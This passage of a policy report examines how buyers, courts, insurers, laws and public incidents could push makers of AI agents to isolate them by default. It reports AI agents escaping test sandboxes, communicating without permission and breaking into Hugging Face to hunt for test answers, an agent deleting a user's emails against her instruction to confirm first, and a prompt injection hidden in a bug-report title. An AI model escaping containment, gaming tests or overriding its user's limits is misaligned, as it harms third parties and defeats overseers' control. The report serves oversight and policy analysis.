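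Today's buyers can get some guidance from companies that run agents themselves. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the experience of two Microsoft engineers whose agent investigates and repairs cloud services. After a year of using it, they assume it will eventually do the wrong thing, perhaps because of a misleading line in a log file. They therefore want to put controls where the agent can't inspect or influence them, and they still require human approval for serious, irreversible actions.

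The article describes Microsoft's own product, but a buyer could use it to ask suppliers which limits would hold if the model followed none of its instructions. Purchasing rules that explicitly require isolation for agents remain hard to find.

Purchasing rules also have no effect on free software such as OpenClaw, which an employee can install without asking anyone. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), said that far too many people run it on their own devices with no virtual machine or other boundary. Protection that companies demand may take years to reach households, as it did with Windows NT. The wait should be shorter for agents, because companies and individuals often use the same program.

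### Courts and insurers

Lawsuits could make vendors pay for harm that now falls on other people. Cash machines are an encouraging precedent, since Anderson found that fraud was lower where the banks carried the burden of proof.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face that July, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit, without proper oversight. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that it was being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

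The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while disclosing only 27 publicly. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be:

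80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would barely affect OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by counting each person the company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. A court order to change how OpenAI isolates its tests would probably matter more than the fines.

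The suit is a weak precedent for people who use agents at home. It concerns a laboratory's internal tests and, in part, what OpenAI told the public. A vendor could reduce the risk of being sued over its public statements by promising less, without adding any isolation. The case may also take years, although state officials started quickly. In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, and CyberScoop reported that Alabama had issued a subpoena.

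Europe's revised Product Liability Directive applies more directly to households. It counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim for the lost data, which the old directive did not clearly allow.

The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, although a court can presume this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A judge might accept that an agent without a sandbox is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but no court has had the chance to decide this under the new rules. The directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone, so the family in the plumber example could not claim just because a stranger learned when they would be out. It also excludes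 free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, so it may not cover OpenClaw.

Insurers could act sooner than courts, because many policies come up for renewal every year. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers began asking companies to use a second login check, such as a code from a phone, before they would sell cover. They could ask about sandboxes in the same way. Suppose one company in 100 suffers a $500,000 loss from an agent each year, and sandboxes would prevent half of those losses:

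expected loss without a sandbox = 1% × $500,000 = $5,000, and with one = $2,500

An insurer could then offer a discount of up to $2,500. But insurers have little experience of claims involving agents, so they can't yet calculate the real figures. Some exclude AI instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. An exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it doesn't reward the company for using a sandbox, so it is less useful than a discount.

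### Laws and standards

Lawmakers have already changed the defaults of some consumer products. Since 2024, for example, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices such as cameras and doorbells. An inspector can check compliance by examining a new device. A comparable rule for agents would require them to limit file and network access by default.

No major law in force contains such a rule for agents. The closest is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in Europe. It has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but most of its duties for manufacturers don't apply until December 2027.

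The Act's requirements are general. Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces two that bear on isolation. Manufacturers must limit the ways an attacker can get in, and they must reduce the impact of an incident with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". A sandbox is an obvious way to reduce the impact, but neither requirement mentions one, and an agent maker might argue that approval prompts or a second model are appropriate. Much will depend on the detailed technical standards that accompany the Act.

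The US Congress has several proposals but has passed no law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability provision would have covered Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests.

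*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) cites models that broke out of test environments as a reason for the bill. Its summary lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, but doesn't mention sandboxes. The government could presumably include isolation in its standards later, but the bill is about the most advanced models, not the many small programs that connect those models to someone's files.

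The bill would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Passage is far from certain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Lawmakers can write a bill quickly after an incident, but it may not address the cause. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could shorten an attack, but it would not keep an agent inside its sandbox.

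The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force gave the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could examine how a developer isolates its tests, but hiring one doesn't oblige the developer to fix any problems the auditor finds.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has begun an initiative on AI agents. The initiative's priorities include industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov, and the law firm Pillsbury describes requests for comments due in March and April 2026. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but they have more force when large buyers copy them into contracts, so this work may matter most as contract wording for those buyers.

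### Could a rule come too early?

Some people object that an early rule could make a weak design permanent. If lawmakers had regulated coding agents in February 2025, when Claude Code launched with approval prompts, they might reasonably have required a prompt before every risky command. Makers would then have had to keep showing prompts even after people in Anthropic's test approved most of the dangerous commands.

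A rule can also favour large vendors. If an audit costs $500,000, a maker with 5 million users pays 10 cents per user, while a maker with 5,000 users pays $100. Large companies also have more influence over the rule's content. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers served the company's business interests and could prevent stronger regulation later. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body together. Such a body would have the expertise to write good rules, but its largest members would have an incentive to favour rules they already meet.

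Supporters of regulation can answer much of this by proposing rules that require a result instead of a mechanism. A law could require that, by default, an agent's commands cannot change files outside the folders its user has chosen, whatever the model outputs. Li and colleagues' scripted tests already check something similar. A maker could comply with a container, a virtual machine or a method invented later.

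A small maker doesn't have to spend $500,000 on such a test. Zed, a much smaller company than OpenAI, already turns a sandbox on by default. Waiting also makes isolation harder to add, because the number of tool servers built to run with full access keeps growing.

This reply works well for sandboxes around commands but is weaker for separation inside the agent, between its tools and its sources of text. The best-known designs for that still make many models much less useful, and there is no agreed test for them. A law requiring one of them now could well do what the objectors fear.

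### The incidents of 2026

OpenClaw had a series of public embarrassments in early 2026. Krebs on Security recounts that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A runtime rule requiring her confirmation before each deletion would have helped, but a file sandbox would not, because the agent had permission to manage her email.

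Another attack began in January, when someone targeted the coding assistant Cline by hiding an instruction in the title of a bug report that an AI agent was going to read. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. This came close to the worm Willison described, but it didn't spread by itself from one victim's agent to the next.

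The responses were quick but mostly optional. In February OpenClaw began having VirusTotal scan the skills in its marketplace, and in March Nvidia announced NemoClaw. OpenClaw still had no sandbox by default late in the year. Users keep that default unless they read about the problems and choose a safer version.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a much larger change, though in a different place. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards removed. Its agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes without internet access. They got out through an internal service the sandboxes could reach, communicated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

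| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handle the problem don't learn how serious it is |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload the internal service, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
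| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in and announces strict temporary controls |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and a list of lasting changes |

OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was accepting slower research in return for the temporary controls. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the lasting changes. The company is building more isolated sandboxes and arranging its networks so that compromising one service isn't enough to give an agent internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning when its more capable models use tools in tests or training. It also paused some training, and in August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

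OpenAI published these changes about five weeks after disclosure, although some of the work was unfinished. Microsoft took a year after Blaster to turn on the Windows firewall. The OpenAI incident had most of the features that made earlier incidents effective at prompting changes. Investigators could trace the cause, a single company was responsible, and part of the fix already existed. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, the company already monitored much of its other work, but not these tests.

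Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI could also tighten its sandboxes without breaking any customer's software, because it owned both the agents and the systems they ran on. The changes inconvenienced its own researchers instead. This fits the earlier cases, in which vendors moved quickly when they had little third-party software to preserve.

The speed is less impressive if measured from late May, when the first team noticed the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out. Like the customers who complained about Windows before 2002, the people who saw the early evidence had less effect than the public failure did.

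The changes may still not be enough for the strongest models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that testing these models may require environments with no outside connection. Laboratory tests can run that way, but an assistant that answers email needs a connection.

There is little sign that the break-in improved the defaults on people's own computers. Codex's default sandbox and Microsoft's container preview both came before the break-in, and Anthropic's change to Claude Code that August left the sandbox optional.

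### How the pressures compare

The first column of numbers ranks the pressures by how strong the evidence is that they change isolation, and the second by how soon they could affect agents on people's own computers. The times are rough estimates.

| Pressure | Rank by evidence | Rank by speed | Best evidence | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owners | 1 | 3 | Phone apps and the Mac App Store | One to three years, if they impose a rule |
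| Public incidents | 2 | 1 | The firewall after Blaster, and OpenAI's test systems | Weeks to a year after a suitable incident |
| Large buyers | 3 | 2 | Windows NT in government and offices | Several months to two years |
| Liability and insurance | 4 | 5 | Banks' treatment of disputed withdrawals | Several years for court decisions, less for insurers |
| Laws and standards | 5 | 4 | Rules on default passwords | December 2027 or later |

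The evidence is strongest for pressure from platform owners, because the Mac allows a fairly direct comparison between apps sold inside and outside Apple's store. It is weakest for laws, because none has yet had a measurable effect on agents. Laws could still matter most for small makers, who may have no large customers or store rules to satisfy.

Incidents are the fastest pressure but the least dependable, because they are unpredictable and the response tends to fix only what failed. If a well-known coding agent damaged many users' files, its maker could turn on an existing sandbox within weeks. After a similar failure in an agent that needs a user's email, calendar and files together, the maker would probably add more warnings and prompts first, because it would have no equally simple fix.
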